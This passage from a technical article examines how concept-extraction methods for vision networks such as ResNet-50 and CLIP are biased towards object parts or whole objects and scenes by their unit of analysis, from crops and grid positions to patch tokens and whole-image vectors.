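Individual concepts also tracked whole objects fairly well. For each category in Caltech101, a dataset of labelled objects, Choi and Lim chose the concept that best indicated its presence in the training images. On new images, these concepts reached an average F1 score of 0.83, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. For textures, the average was 0.57. A concept could score well by responding to one distinctive part of an object, so a high score doesn't prove that the concept represents the whole object.

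Choi and Lim also contrast their concepts with those of HU-MCD, which uses object-shaped segments. HU-MCD's examples include "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while the autoencoder's include "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets", and the states "landing" and "flying". Choi and Lim call their own concepts more granular, and they are in the sense that "military aircraft" is a narrower kind of aeroplane, though not a smaller piece of one. The autoencoder analyses smaller units than HU-MCD, but its examples of objects are whole aircraft, while HU-MCD's include a tail.

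This is a reason not to assume that small units always lead to small concepts, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The autoencoder used CLIP instead of ResNet-50 and shared thousands of concepts among all classes, whereas HU-MCD finds far fewer for each class. A dictionary with thousands of concepts can include several kinds of aircraft. Asking a language model for "clear and specific words" may also favour the names of familiar objects over descriptions of their parts.

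### Positions are pieces too

ICE, MCD and the autoencoder take in the whole photograph, but they still divide it inside the network, where a fixed grid determines the units.

| Unit | Width in a 224-pixel image | Share of the image | What can influence its activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop in CRAFT | 64 pixels | 8.2% | Only the crop |
| Final position in ResNet-50 | 32 pixels | 2.0% | An area up to 483 pixels wide |
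| Patch token in CLIP ViT-L | 14 pixels | 0.4% | The whole image |
| Whole-image vector | 224 pixels | 100% | The whole image |

Each position in ResNet-50's last layer corresponds to an area a quarter the size of a CRAFT crop and about the size of an average segment at ACE's middle level. More importantly, the activation there can depend on the surrounding image, which cropping removes.

In a convolutional network, the choice of layer affects both the spacing of the positions and how much of the image each one depends on. ResNet-50 begins with filters 7 pixels wide, followed by a pooling step that covers three positions. Both move two positions at a time. After these two steps, each position depends on a region 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are four pixels apart. No position there can respond to an entire ear 40 pixels wide, so grouping can produce only edges, colours and small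 textures. In the last layer, the receptive field is wide enough for a whole dog, but the positions are 32 pixels apart. An eye 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of one position's square, so the activation there also depends on the surrounding fur. ICE could still find a concept for eyes, but its heatmap would be too coarse to outline an eye.

Transformers don't have the same trade-off. A patch token starts with information from its own 14 by 14 pixels, and attention lets it draw on any other patch from the first layer on. The spacing between tokens stays the same throughout the network. Patch size still limits how precisely a concept can be located. Choi and Lim report that their heatmaps were less accurate for small objects because the grid was coarse.

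A dog that fills half the image occupies about 24 grid positions in ResNet-50's last layer and 128 patches in CLIP. The dog comes out as one concept only if most of those positions share a response and the method groups them by that response rather than by their differences. A method based on positions is therefore still more likely to find parts than whole objects, even though the network receives the whole image.

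### Why whole-image vectors lean the other way

Averaging neighbouring positions before grouping them would make the units larger without changing what the network receives. The blocks could grow from single positions to two by two, and eventually to the whole grid. If ears and noses merged into one group as the blocks grew, the enlargement of crops and their missing context couldn't be the reason.

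However, the merger wouldn't reveal a new response to the whole dog. If **SP** reproduces every position exactly, then averaging the rows of **S** within each block and multiplying by the same **P** reproduces every block. A network such as ResNet-50 computes its whole-image vector by averaging its positions, so the vector can't contain anything the positions lack. If the network responds to the whole dog at this layer, the response must already be present at individual positions.

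Leaving the image whole changes which differences the grouping method can detect. Choi and Lim found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show them on beaches and 15% underwater. Suppose a layer has separate numbers for shell, head, sand and water, and the turtle always takes up the same share of the frame. Averaging over each photograph then gives (0.25, 0.05, 0.7, 0) for a beach or (0.25, 0.05, 0, 0.7) for underwater. If NMF is limited to two concepts, it can reproduce these averages exactly only by using "turtle on a beach" and "turtle underwater". Single positions from the same photographs would instead give shell, head, sand and water as concepts.

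If the turtle's size varies but its head and shell keep their proportions, three concepts fit the averages exactly: sand, water, and a whole turtle in the direction (5, 1, 0, 0). Whole-image vectors are biased towards objects and scenes because objects and scenes vary from one photograph to the next, while the parts of an object tend to appear together. This bias comes from using the whole image as the unit, just as the bias towards parts comes from using small crops.

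A transformer's whole-image token needs separate treatment because attention can combine the patches in ways that depend on their content, rather than just averaging them. The token may therefore hold a response that no patch token has. CLIP is trained to match whole images with their captions, and captions more often mention a dog on a beach than a dog's ear. This probably pushes the token further towards objects and scenes.

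Choi and Lim's autoencoder uses one dictionary for both kinds of token, so it could help to measure the difference. Researchers could count how many of the concepts active on each kind stand for parts, objects or scenes. Only one in 257 training examples is a whole-image token, so a fair count would also need an autoencoder trained on equal numbers of both. The count would have to be repeated with autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Choi and Lim's scores hardly changed across four such runs, but Fel and colleagues found that many of the individual concepts in ordinary sparse autoencoders can change from one run to the next.
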